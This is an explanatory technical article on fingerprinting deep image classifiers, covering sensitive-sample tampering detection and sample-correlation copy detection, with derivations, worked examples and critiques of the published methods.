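# Sensitive-sample and sample-correlation fingerprints for detecting copied deep networks

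## What a model fingerprint is and what it has to survive

A model fingerprint is a set of chosen inputs and a trained neural network's outputs for them, or a summary of those outputs. The network's owner keeps the fingerprint and later sends the same inputs to another network to find out whether that network is the owner's, an altered version of it, or unrelated. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Two methods from this research, sensitive samples (2019) and sample correlation (2022), are both called fingerprinting but serve different purposes.

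Suppose a company has trained a classifier to recognise plant diseases from photographs, and a rival opens an online service that does the same job suspiciously well. The rival may have trained its own network, or it may have obtained the company's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a network behaves. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) lists malware and insiders among the ways this can happen. The company cannot inspect the rival's weights. It has only black-box access, which means it can upload images and read the service's answers. If those answers match its own classifier's on most of the images it chose, the company has grounds for suspicion. Cao and colleagues expect it to then collect other evidence and perhaps file a lawsuit.

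Services differ in how much of a classifier's output they return. For each image, a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish services that return the probabilities, services that return the few most likely labels, and services that return only the top one. The less a service returns, the less a tester can detect. Suppose the company's network rates a leaf 51% rust, 47% blight and 2% healthy, while an altered version rates it 60%, 38% and 2%. The probabilities reveal the change, but the top label is "rust" both times. A much smaller shift toward blight would have changed the label. Cao and colleagues assume label-only access, the hardest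 case, as do Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

The company could have prepared for theft by watermarking its network, which means planting a mark during training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*, describe a typical method in which the owner picks a secret key and a string of bits, then adds a second term to the loss, the error that training minimises. This term grows when the key fails to extract the right bits from a chosen group of weights, so training pushes those weights towards encoding those bits. Reading this kind of mark requires the suspect model's weights. Other watermarks can be read from a model's answers. The owner gives arbitrary labels to some odd images, mixes them into the training data, and later checks whether a suspect model returns those labels.

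Fingerprinting does not change how a network is trained. The owner takes the finished network and looks for inputs on which its behaviour is already distinctive. The method therefore works on old networks that nobody can retrain, and it does not reduce accuracy. Cao and colleagues cite a watermark that lowered the accuracy of a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by half a percent after the owner had embedded only 20 marked images. That loss matters because a redesign of one well-known architecture, which took much trial and error, had gained about one percent on the same data.

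Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Queries, Representation & Detection* that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, offers no theoretical guarantee on the rate of false alarms. An owner who plants a random string of bits as a watermark can calculate how likely an unrelated network is to contain it by chance, but a fingerprint is a peculiarity found in a finished network, so the owner must test other networks to learn how rare it is.

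Authors use "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning*, embed ownership information in a network's filters and call that a fingerprint, though by the usage above it is a watermark. Not all watermarks serve to prove ownership. Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024), in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, review marks that owners plant so that tampering will break them. Whether a mark is planted or found therefore does not determine whether it should survive changes to the model.

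### Tampering detection and copy detection

Sensitive samples were designed to detect tampering. He and colleagues consider a customer who uploads a classifier to a cloud provider and wants to know that the provider is running exactly what she supplied. The provider might quietly substitute a compressed network to save storage, or an intruder might implant a trojan, a hidden rule that misdirects the network only when a trigger appears. In their example, a face-recognition system works normally until someone puts on a particular pair of glasses, and then identifies the wearer as one fixed person. The customer still has the original network, so she knows what an intact copy would answer. She needs inputs whose answers change at the slightest alteration to the network, so that a single changed label reveals tampering. He and colleagues claim zero false positives because the same weights always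 give the same output, which is true as long as the provider's computation is deterministic.

Sample correlation was built to detect copies, which is the plant-disease company's problem. In *Are You Stealing My Model?*, Guan, Liang and He (2022) assume that the thief has altered the network, either to escape detection or to put it to use, so the answers have to survive alteration. They must also differ in unrelated models, meaning networks trained without any use of the source model, because any competent classifier labels a clear photograph of a cat "cat". Researchers call these two requirements robustness and uniqueness. Cao and colleagues apply uniqueness even to two networks with the same architecture and the same public training data. If their random starting weights differ, they count as different models, and a fingerprint of one must not match the other.

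Both the cloud customer and the company should be able to detect a fine-tuned version of the source model, but they need opposite evidence. The customer detects tampering when the model's outputs differ from the original's, while the company detects copying when they match. An input whose label changes after light fine-tuning therefore works for the customer but not for the company. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *FBI*, accordingly distinguish fragile fingerprints from robust ones. Li, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Rethinking the Fragility and Robustness of Fingerprints of Deep Neural Networks*, show that one framework, in which the tester scales the size of the modification, can evaluate both kinds, and that their key measures are then duals of each other.

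Researchers do not always separate tampering detection from theft detection. Godinot and colleagues describe tampering detection as a closely related problem, yet they also list sensitive samples among the schemes for detecting stolen models. Sensitive samples were designed to detect tampering, so poor results at detecting theft would not count against them in that role. Their success at detecting tampering is also no evidence that they can recognise a thief's modified copy.

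### How a copy comes to differ from its source

A copier who has the weights has the easiest options for altering the model, such as fine-tuning, which continues the training for a while, usually on the copier's own data. Last-layer fine-tuning adjusts only the final layer, which converts the network's internal features into class scores. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the layers. Cao and colleagues add a harsher version of each, in which the copier first resets the last layer to fresh starting values.

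Pruning removes parts of the network that seem unimportant. Cao and colleagues remove either the weights with the smallest absolute values or whole filters, then retrain briefly to recover accuracy. Guan and colleagues remove neurons according to how strongly they respond. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with less precision, which saves memory. A cloud provider has reasons other than concealment to prune or quantize a model, so tests of tampering detection also include both operations.

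Transfer learning adapts the network to a similar task. Guan and colleagues take a classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and retrain it on ten classes from a related dataset, CIFAR-100. This defeats any fingerprint that depends on the suspect network returning the owner's label, because the retrained network no longer has that label.

Model extraction needs no weights at all. The copier sends images to the source model, records the answers, and trains a new network to reproduce them. If the service returns only labels, the new network learns from those. If it returns probabilities, Guan and colleagues have the copier minimise a mixture of two errors:

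α · KL(new model, source model) + (1 − α) · CE(new model, source label)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. CE, the cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for missing the label, and α sets the balance between the two. The authors divide the logits by 20 to flatten the probabilities before comparing them, so that small differences among the source model's probabilities for the wrong classes also affect the result. The new network can have a different architecture and need not share any weights with its source. Godinot and colleagues consider recognising such a network a fundamentally different task from recognising a lightly altered copy, and they note that extraction also takes the thief far more effort.

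Adversarial training is the modification aimed most directly at fingerprints. For each training image, the copier finds the small change to the pixels that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. Guan and colleagues apply this after extraction, using the source model's labels as targets so that the copier does not have to label anything by hand. A copier can also leave the weights unchanged and alter how the service handles inputs and predictions. Maho and colleagues include services that compress incoming images as JPEGs, or that add noise to an image several times and combine the predictions.

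However a copier alters the model, the copy has to stay accurate enough to be useful. Papers set different limits on how much accuracy it can lose. Cao and colleagues stop pruning once accuracy has fallen by more than 3%, while Maho and colleagues admit any variant that loses less than 15% of the original's accuracy. The looser limit admits more heavily altered copies, so a method that detects every copy under the tighter limit may miss some under the looser one. Maho and colleagues also exclude copiers with the data, skill and computing power to train a good network from scratch, because a network trained that way would not derive from the owner's model.

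### How researchers measure success

The basic measure in tampering detection is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes after somebody modifies the model. Hoque and colleagues define it for a single input as the probability that a model picked at random from a stated collection of modified models labels it differently from the original. A flip rate therefore applies only to the kinds of modification used to measure it, since an input whose label changes after pruning may keep its label after a trojan is inserted.

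The missing rate is the share of altered models that a whole set of test inputs fails to expose. Suppose that ordinary photographs have a flip rate of 5%, that specially chosen inputs have a flip rate of 40%, and that the owner sends ten of either kind. If the flips are independent, no label changes for 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of altered models with the photographs, and for 0.60¹⁰, or about 0.6%, with the chosen inputs. Real flips are not fully independent. He and colleagues observe that when a neuron stays inactive on some input, small changes to the weights connected to it do not show in the output, so ten inputs that leave the same neurons inactive all miss changes to those neurons' weights.

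Copy detection gives each suspect a score, such as the share of its answers that match the source model's, and the owner has to choose a threshold above which a suspect counts as a copy. Suppose four copies score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, while of twenty unrelated models, one scores 0.85, another scores 0.82 and the rest score below 0.50.

AUC is the probability that a random copy gets a higher copy score than a random unrelated model, and 0.5 is chance. The four copies and twenty unrelated models form 80 pairs. The two highest-scoring copies score above all twenty unrelated models, and the other two score above eighteen each, so the copy scores higher in 76 pairs and the AUC is 0.95. TPR at 5% FPR (true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate) is the share of copies caught when at most 5% of unrelated models are flagged. Five percent of twenty is one model, so the threshold must be above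 0.82. Only two of the four copies exceed it, which gives a TPR of 50%.

Guan and colleagues report AUC. Godinot and colleagues prefer the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate, arguing that a false accusation has serious consequences. Their metric is more relevant to an owner considering going to court, but it is still lenient, since it allows one in twenty unrelated models to be flagged.

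### Fingerprints near the decision boundary

Both methods are usually compared with an earlier approach that uses adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier mislabels them. The alteration moves the image across the decision boundary, the set of inputs on which the two leading classes tie. Because training is partly random, two networks with the same architecture and data agree on clear images but have different boundaries, so inputs close to a boundary can be used to distinguish them.

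IPGuard, the method of Cao and colleagues, picks two classes i and j, starts from an input that the source model labels i, and adjusts it to minimise

ReLU(Zᵢ − Zⱼ + k) + ReLU(max Zₜ − Zᵢ)

where Z stands for the logits, t runs over all the other classes, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum reaches zero when class j leads class i by at least k and no other class is ahead of i. The owner collects 100 such inputs and counts how many of the suspect's labels match. The margin k sets the compromise. With k at zero the input can lie on the boundary itself, where a trivial modification may flip it. With a large k, unrelated models begin to agree as well.

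Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, turn this compromise into an inequality. They find the smallest change δ that carries an image over the boundary and stretch it by a factor τ, which must satisfy

1 + 2ε / (c‖δ‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ‖)

Here ε is the largest shift in the logits that modification causes, and c is how steeply the source model's preference changes at the boundary. On the right, m is the smallest margin by which unrelated models favour the original label, and L bounds how fast their logits can change. Heavy modification raises the lower limit, and small margins in unrelated models reduce the upper one. The authors discard images for which no value of τ fits between the two limits. They estimate ε, m and L from finite pools of copies and unrelated models, so the accuracy of the limits depends on those pools.

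Nils Lukas, Yuxuan Zhang and Florian Kerschbaum addressed model extraction in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019). A conferrable example is an adversarial example that fools the source model and its copies but not unrelated models. To find such examples, the owner first trains a collection of copies and unrelated models, and Guan and colleagues object to the computing time this takes.

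Sensitive samples look much like adversarial examples because both are slightly altered natural images. He et al. choose the alterations to make the model's output as sensitive as possible to changes in its weights, whether or not the label is wrong. Guan et al. compare models by how closely each model's answers to different inputs resemble one another. They do not test for matching wrong labels, because adversarial training can erase the matches and transfer learning makes them meaningless.

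## How inputs are chosen for their sensitivity to a model's weights

A cloud customer who suspects her provider of serving a different network cannot check by asking for a checksum of the weights file. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018), the extended version of their sensitive-sample paper, points out that a dishonest provider can compute the checksum from the original file while serving another network. The customer has to rely on the network's answers instead, and she can use her own copy of the weights to calculate how strongly the answer to each input depends on them.

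### From a weight change to a measure of sensitivity

Write f(W, x) for the network's outputs on an input x, with one output fᵢ for each class. W is a list of the weights under consideration, which may be all of them or only some. If somebody changes W to W + Δw, the outputs move by a squared distance of

D(x) = Σᵢ [fᵢ(W + Δw, x) − fᵢ(W, x)]²

The ideal test input is the x that makes D as large as possible. The customer cannot calculate D, though, because she does not know Δw. He and colleagues begin by replacing each output with its first-order Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation that is accurate for small changes:

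fᵢ(W + Δw, x) ≈ fᵢ(W, x) + gᵢ(x) · Δw

Here gᵢ is the gradient of output i, the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight in W. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of Δw. Putting it into D gives

D(x) ≈ Σᵢ (gᵢ(x) · Δw)²

This still contains Δw. He and colleagues then treat each term as proportional to the squared length of its gradient, drop Δw, and define the sensitivity of the network's outputs at x as

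S(x) = Σᵢ ‖gᵢ(x)‖² = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²_F

The right-hand side is a squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries in a matrix of all the derivatives, with one row per class and one column per weight. S depends only on the original network and the input, so the customer can compute it before she uploads anything.

### When a gradient's length can replace an unknown change

Dropping Δw is the weak step in this derivation. The exact relation is

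(gᵢ · Δw)² = ‖gᵢ‖² ‖Δw‖² cos²θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the gradient and the weight change. That angle differs from input to input, so the input with the longest gradient need not be the one whose output moves most. Take a network with one output and two weights. Input A has the gradient (3, 0) and input B has (0, 1), which gives A a sensitivity of 9 and B a sensitivity of 1. If somebody alters only the second weight, by 0.1, then B's output moves by 0.1 and A's does not move at all.

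The proportionality does hold on average if the weight change is random in a particular way. Suppose the entries of Δw have mean zero, are uncorrelated, and all have the same variance σ². Squaring gᵢ · Δw produces products of pairs of entries. The products of two different entries average to zero, and each squared entry averages to σ², so

E[D(x)] ≈ σ² S(x)

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, do the same algebra for random noise added to a network's inputs instead of its weights. They call the result average-case sensitivity and contrast it with research on adversarial examples, which concerns highly specific directions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses the identity in a proof, with random vectors whose entries are 1 or −1, and cites Hutchinson (1989) for it.

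Some weight changes look roughly random. Choi and Choi (1990), in *Sensitivity analysis of weights in multi-layer perceptron realizing continuous mappings*, studied statistical errors in weights because hardware stores weights with limited precision. Quantization raises the same issue today. *VerIDeep* (He et al.) tested the most favourable case for the theory, with changes that closely match its assumption of randomness. It added Gaussian noise to randomly selected weights in a single-layer face recogniser and detected more than 95% of the alterations when the noise affected 1% of the weights.

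A trojan is different, because whoever implants it wants the network to keep answering ordinary inputs correctly, and so looks for a Δw that is nearly perpendicular to the gradients of ordinary images. A sensitive sample starts out as an ordinary image. If the optimisation lengthens its gradient without changing the direction, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and Δw stays close to zero, and much of the extra length does not help detect the trojan. The derivation does not rule this out, so only experiments with real trojans can show how much it matters.

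For any small weight change Δw, D(x) is at most about ‖Δw‖² S(x), so a small change will barely show at an input with low S. S sets no lower limit on D(x), so the particular change an intruder makes may barely show even at an input with high S.

Later methods keep versions of this assumption. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) assumes that tampering is equally likely to shift the nearby decision boundary in any direction. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) again uses a gradient's length in place of an unknown change, this time to choose prompts for language models. The alternative, used in MiSentry (Hoque and colleagues), is to build a collection of modified networks and look for inputs on which they disagree with the original. This requires no assumption about random directions, but the modifications in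 the collection must resemble those an intruder will make.

### Searching for a sensitive input

Left without limits, an optimiser could raise S by producing an image that no real user would send. He and colleagues therefore start from a natural image v₀ and look for the x that maximises S(x) under two constraints:

x ∈ [0, 255]ᵐ and ‖x − v₀‖ ≤ ε

The range constraint keeps all m pixel values valid. The distance constraint keeps the result close to v₀, so that the provider will not notice it is a test. *VerIDeep* divides the distance by ‖v₀‖, which lets a bright image change by more than a dark one, and reports that this generally works better.

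Their search method is projected gradient ascent, which means climbing in small steps and pulling the image back into the valid range after each one:

1. For each class output, compute the squared length of its gradient with respect to the weights.
2. Compute how the sum of these squared lengths, which is S, would change with each pixel, and move all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it.
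3. Clip any pixel that has fallen below 0 or risen above 255.
4. Repeat until the image is more than ε away from v₀, or until 1,000 steps have passed.

S consists of derivatives with respect to weights, and step 2 differentiates it again with respect to pixels, so each step takes more computation than a step of ordinary training on the same image. He and colleagues needed 3.2 seconds per input on a single graphics card, which is a short time for a fingerprint that the customer makes once for each version of her network.

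The published algorithm clips the image to the allowed pixel range at every step, but it uses the distance limit ε only to decide when to stop. The search therefore returns the point where its path leaves the permitted region, and there may be more sensitive images elsewhere inside that region. Because the algorithm checks the distance before each step and not after, the final image can also be slightly beyond ε.

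To show how the limit affects sensitivity, He and colleagues removed it and ran one search for 50,000 steps on VGG-Face, a face-recognition network. Sensitivity rose substantially and then levelled off, while visible artefacts built up in the picture. A customer who chooses a larger ε gets a more sensitive input that looks less natural.

They included only the last layer's weights in W, reasoning that the outputs are most sensitive to this layer and that every attack they knew of had to modify it. An intruder could still alter earlier layers and leave the last one alone. The gradients in S would not cover those weights, but the change could still show in the outputs because earlier layers determine the last layer's input.

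### What the sensitivity measures in the last layer

If W is restricted to the last layer, we can write S out in full. The following calculation is not from He and colleagues.

Let h be the last hidden activation, the list of numbers that the final layer receives. The final layer multiplies h by a weight matrix V and adds a bias b to get the logits, z = Vh + b, and the probabilities are p = softmax(z). If logit k rises slightly, the probability of class k rises at the rate pₖ(1 − pₖ), and the probability of any other class i falls at the rate pᵢpₖ. These rates are the entries of the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. Logit k in turn changes at the rate hⱼ with the weight that connects it to hidden neuron j, and at the rate 1 with its own bias. Multiplying the rates, squaring them and adding everything up gives

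S = ‖diag(p) − ppᵀ‖²_F × (‖h‖² + 1)

So S is the product of a softmax factor, which depends only on the probabilities, and an activation factor, which depends only on the size of h.

With two classes, all four entries of the matrix have size p₁p₂, and the softmax factor is 4(p₁p₂)². This factor is 0.25 at p = (0.5, 0.5) and about 0.00039 at p = (0.99, 0.01), which is about 640 times smaller. An image classified with 99% confidence would therefore need a hidden activation roughly 25 times as long to reach the same S as an image with equal class probabilities. Maximising S thus tends to push images towards a class boundary, although the definition of S includes no explicit term for this.

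The softmax factor shrinks as more classes tie. If K classes share the probability equally, the factor is (K − 1)/K², which is 0.25 for two classes, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. S therefore ranks a two-way tie above a ten-way tie with the same activation. Bai, He and colleagues derive a measure from cross-entropy that gives the opposite ranking, so they look for places where many classes meet. Both measures are based on random weight changes, but they rank ties differently because they measure the change in output differently.

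The activation factor can also raise S. The single-layer face recogniser has no hidden layer, so h is the image itself, and brightening the image increases S directly. The sensitive samples for that network were brighter than the originals, which He and colleagues attribute to many pixels having reached the maximum of 255. The formula may explain why the search pushed them that high.

Maximising S moves an image towards a boundary only because the network's output includes the softmax, as *VerIDeep* defines it. If the customer measured changes in the raw logits of a network with C classes, S would be C(‖h‖² + 1), which does not depend on the probabilities. For weights in earlier layers, S does not factor as simply, but the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ still multiplies every derivative, so confident predictions reduce sensitivity throughout the network.

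### Why one input is not enough

A single input can have a high S and still fail to reveal changes to many weights, because S sums squared derivatives over all the weights and many of those derivatives can be zero. In the last-layer formula, the derivative with respect to any weight leaving hidden neuron j contains the factor hⱼ, so all of these derivatives are zero when the neuron is inactive (hⱼ = 0).

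The proof in *VerIDeep* applies the same reasoning to any layer. Let a neuron with activation α feed the next layer's neuron u₁ through the weight w. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂w = (∂f/∂u₁) × (∂u₁/∂w) = (∂f/∂u₁) × α

which is zero when α is zero. The Taylor expansion then reduces to f(w + Δw, x) ≈ f(w, x), so the output stays where it was.

As long as a neuron stays inactive on an input, changing a weight that leaves it doesn't affect the output for that input, however large the change. This is a stronger result than the proof requires. The next layer receives w × α, and when α is zero this product is zero whether w is 0.7 or 7. A change to a weight that enters the neuron can affect the output if it is large enough. Under ReLU, the neuron is inactive because the sum it receives is negative. A small change to an incoming weight leaves the sum negative, but a large one can push it above zero and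 activate the neuron.

The customer therefore needs several inputs that activate different neurons. To find them, He and colleagues generate a pool of 500 sensitive samples, record which neurons each one activates, and pick k samples that together activate as many neurons as possible. They call this procedure Maximum Active-Neuron Cover (MANC). Finding the best k samples is a maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. MANC therefore uses a greedy search that, in each round, adds the sample that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

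Suppose a layer has six neurons, the pool holds four samples, and the customer wants two of them.

| Sample | Neurons it activates | New neurons in round 1 | New neurons in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | already chosen |
| B | 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 |

MANC picks A and then B, which ties with C but comes first. The pair covers five neurons and misses neuron 6, so neither sample would detect an intruder who changed only the weights leaving neuron 6. B and C together would have covered all six, but the greedy search never considers that pair because it keeps A once it has picked it. It does avoid D, which may be sensitive but covers no neuron that A misses.

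On VGG-Face, ten samples chosen by MANC activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or about 80%. A change confined to the outgoing weights of the other 800 neurons, which were inactive on all ten samples, would go undetected. Such a change would be unusual, since most of the attacks that He and colleagues consider alter far more of the network. In their experiments, sets chosen by MANC missed fewer altered networks than random sets from the same pool.

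Inputs chosen to activate many neurons can still be insensitive to the weights for some classes. In the last-layer formula, if class k has a probability near zero on some input, every entry of diag(p) − ppᵀ that involves k is also near zero. For example, a small change to the weights for "healthy" has almost no effect on the output for an image on the border between "rust" and "blight". MANC counts active neurons and ignores which classes the model is close to predicting, so all its choices could in principle lie along a few boundaries. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a selection rule that spreads the inputs over more of the decision boundary.

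### How sensitive samples differ from adversarial examples

Sensitive samples resemble adversarial examples, which an attacker makes by changing an image from x to x + Δx until a fixed network gives a wrong answer. But a customer who uses a sensitive sample z′ keeps the image fixed and compares the network's output under the weights θ with its output under θ + Δθ.

The attacker follows the derivative of the network's error with respect to the pixels, while the customer follows the derivative of S, which does not involve a correct label.

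Some adversarial images can also be sensitive samples. If the attacker stops as soon as the label changes, the image is just across a decision boundary, where two classes nearly tie and the softmax factor is close to its value at an exact tie. If the attacker continues until the network assigns 99% probability to the wrong class, the factor is 640 times smaller than at a tie, as it is for a confidently correct image. That image would make a poor sensitive sample, although an owner who wants a fingerprint to survive fine-tuning might value its stability.

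### Large changes and label-only answers

The derivation assumes a small Δw, but modifications such as heavy pruning are not small. Suppose a network sorts images into two classes. It gives the correct class a probability of 50% on one image, where the logits are equal, and 99% on another, where they differ by about 4.6. A modification then lowers the correct class's logit by 6, relative to the other class, on both images. The linear approximation predicts that the correct class's probability will fall by 1.5 on the first image, which is impossible, and by 0.06 on the second. The actual fall is just under 0.50 on the first image and 0.79 on the second, from 0.99 to about 0.20, so the image with the lower sensitivity changes more.

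Label-only access creates a separate problem, even if the weight changes are small and perfectly random, because S measures how far the probabilities move, not whether the top label changes. Extending the last-layer calculation shows how much the two can differ. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is added to every weight and bias in the last layer of a two-class network.

| | Lead of the top class, in logits | ‖h‖² + 1 | S | Chance that the label changes |
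|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 | 33% |
| Image 2 | 2 | 100 | 4.4 | 0.2% |

Image 2 has the higher S because its activation is large. Its label almost never changes, because the noise typically shifts the difference between the logits by about 0.7 and the top class leads by 2. On image 1 the typical shift is only 0.22, but that exceeds the lead of 0.1. Whether the label changes depends on the size of the lead relative to the length of the activation, and S combines those two quantities differently. He and colleagues nevertheless use the same objective for all kinds of output. The two later methods named above, from 2024 and 2025, explicitly target decision boundaries for this reason.

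The choice of output in the code can matter just as much. Hoque and colleagues adapted the released implementation of sensitive samples, which they describe as maximising the gradient of an aggregated log-probability statistic, not of the S in the derivation. If that statistic is a plain sum of log-probabilities, then for two classes the softmax factor becomes 2(1 − 2p₁)². This is zero at a tie and about 1.9 at 99% confidence, so maximising it would push images away from the decision boundary. That would fit their finding that these inputs changed label less often than ordinary images under four of six kinds of modification.

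## How similarity between outputs becomes a fingerprint

If a rival has retrained the plant-disease company's classifier to recognise pests, the rival's service returns "aphids" or "mites" instead of "rust" or "blight", so the company can't count matching labels. Sample correlation (SAC) avoids this problem by comparing a model's outputs with one another. If the company's classifier gives nearly the same output for leaf 12 and leaf 40, a copy should also give nearly the same output for both, even if its labels are different.

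Guan and colleagues took this kind of comparison from research on knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". Peng, Jin and colleagues (2019) argued in *Correlation Congruence for Knowledge Distillation* that a student trained to match the teacher's outputs one at a time can still fail to reproduce the relations between those outputs. They therefore added a term to the training loss that grows with the difference between the two networks' tables of similarities. Guan and colleagues compute a similar difference for a suspect network and treat a small value as evidence of copying.

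*ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier fingerprint, also compares a model's outputs with each other, but only in fixed pairs. It matches each ordinary image with an adversarial version of it and records how far apart the model's two outputs are, so a hundred inputs give 50 distances. SAC compares the outputs for every pair of inputs, so the same hundred inputs give 4,950 similarities.

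### The correlation matrix

The owner sends n inputs to the source model and records an output oᵢ for each, normally the list of class probabilities. She then computes the similarity between every two outputs and writes it into a table with n rows and n columns, the correlation matrix C. Guan and colleagues consider two measures of similarity. The first is the cosine of the angle between the outputs:

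Cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · oⱼ) / (‖oᵢ‖ ‖oⱼ‖)

The other is a Gaussian function of the distance between them:

Cᵢⱼ = exp(−‖oᵢ − oⱼ‖² / 2δ²)

The cosine and Gaussian similarities both equal 1 when the outputs are identical. Suppose a three-class model returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for one leaf and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for another. The cosine similarity is 0.92. The Gaussian similarity is 0.96 if δ is 1 but only 0.37 if δ is 0.2, so the owner has to choose δ carefully. Guan and colleagues found that both measures separated copies from unrelated models, and they preferred the cosine because it left a wider gap.

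The owner repeats the procedure on the suspect model with the same inputs and compares the two matrices:

Distance = ‖C_suspect − C_source‖₁ / n²

The L1 norm in the numerator sums the absolute differences between matching entries. Dividing by n² turns the sum into an average, which puts fingerprints of 50 inputs and 200 inputs on about the same scale. Probabilities are never negative, so the cosines between output vectors lie between 0 and 1, and so does the distance. If the distance is at most a threshold d, the suspect counts as a copy.

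### An example with three inputs

Suppose three models sort three images into two classes, A and B, with complete confidence. The cosine similarity between two outputs is then 1 if their labels are the same and 0 if they differ.

| Model | Answers | Inputs it groups together | Labels matching the source | Distance from the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | A, A, B | 1 and 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
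| Copy with its classes renamed | B, B, A | 1 and 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Unrelated model | A, B, B | 2 and 3 | 2 of 3 | 4/9 |

The source model's matrix has the rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The copy has the same matrix, because it also gives the first two images one label and the third another. The unrelated model's rows are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Its matrix differs from the source's in four of the nine entries, two comparing images 1 and 2 and two comparing images 2 and 3. A tester who only counted matching labels would clear the copy and suspect the unrelated model.

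### Why the method can follow a copy to new classes

The renamed copy is a simple case of a geometric fact. Picture each output as an arrow in a space with one axis per class. Renaming the classes swaps the axes, which moves all the arrows together and leaves the angles between them as they were. The same holds for any rotation or reflection Q, because QᵀQ is the identity matrix:

(Qoᵢ) · (Qoⱼ) = oᵢᵀQᵀQoⱼ = oᵢ · oⱼ

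The lengths of the arrows do not change either, so the cosine stays the same. Multiplying all outputs by a positive number also preserves the cosine, because this changes only the arrows' lengths, and the cosine formula divides by those lengths.

The Gaussian version depends on distances instead of angles. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, set out which transformations preserve each quantity. Rotations preserve both, rescaling preserves only angles, and adding the same vector to every output preserves only distances. The last case matters to an owner who works with logits, because adding the same constant to every logit can change the cosines without changing the softmax probabilities. For example, the logits (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding 1 to each logit gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8. Cosines between probabilities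 avoid this problem.

The size of the matrix depends only on the number of inputs, so the owner can compare a ten-class source with a hundred-class suspect. This makes transferred copies testable, but their matrices may not resemble the source's, because transfer learning replaces or retrains the last layer, and the new layer is not simply a rotation of the old one. Klabunde and colleagues note that linear transformations do not generally preserve angles or distances.

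Guan and colleagues rely on the empirical premise that inputs with similar outputs in the source model tend to have similar outputs in a copy. This is reasonable to expect when the copier retrains only the last layer, because almost any last layer will give nearly the same output for two images with nearly the same features in the earlier layers. Images with different outputs in the source model are less certain to stay different, because a new last layer can merge groups that the source model kept apart. Retraining all the layers weakens the premise further because it also changes the features.

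Ignoring the names of classes also discards evidence. If the source model labels every test image "rust" and the suspect labels every one "healthy", both matrices contain only ones and the distance between them is 0. Klabunde and colleagues give this kind of case as a reason not to use such measures on the outputs of classifiers, whose classes normally have fixed meanings. An owner who uses them anyway needs inputs that together receive several different labels from the source model.

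Unrelated models can also arrive at similar angles. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained separately, with the same data and design, tend to preserve the angles between their internal encodings of the inputs. They use this to join parts of networks that never trained together. A competitor's independently trained model may therefore produce a similar matrix, so the fingerprint's reliability depends heavily on which inputs the owner chooses.

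### When the service returns only labels

Under label-only access, the owner has no probabilities from which to compute cosines. Guan and colleagues construct a substitute from the predicted label:

p = (1 − ε) × one-hot label + ε × uniform distribution

The one-hot label assigns 1 to the predicted class and 0 to the rest, and the uniform distribution gives every class the same probability. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, mixing the two gives the predicted class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Guan and colleagues call this a smoothed label and justify it on the grounds that it resembles the output of a teacher network in distillation.

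The smoothing adds no information about the model. Two inputs with the same label still have a cosine of 1. Two inputs with different labels always have the same cosine, which is about 0.023 in this example instead of the 0 that one-hot labels would give. Every distance therefore shrinks by the same 2.3% if the suspect has as many classes as the source. The threshold has to shrink by the same proportion, but the order of the suspects doesn't change.

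Label-only SAC in effect counts the pairs of inputs that one model puts in the same class and the other separates. Statisticians use a similar measure, the Rand index, to compare two ways of sorting objects into groups. The count ignores how close each decision was, so a shift of a few points in a copy's probabilities for a borderline leaf can change all of that leaf's similarities to other leaves at once. In tests by Guan and colleagues, the version with probabilities recognised copies that had been moved to new classes with all layers retrained, but the label-only version did not.

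### Why ordinary inputs are weak

Clear photographs from the owner's own collection make poor inputs, because competent classifiers agree on them whether or not one derives from another. *ModelDiff* (Li and colleagues) gives the example of two cat pictures and one dog picture, for which the matrix would mostly record which pictures show the same animal.

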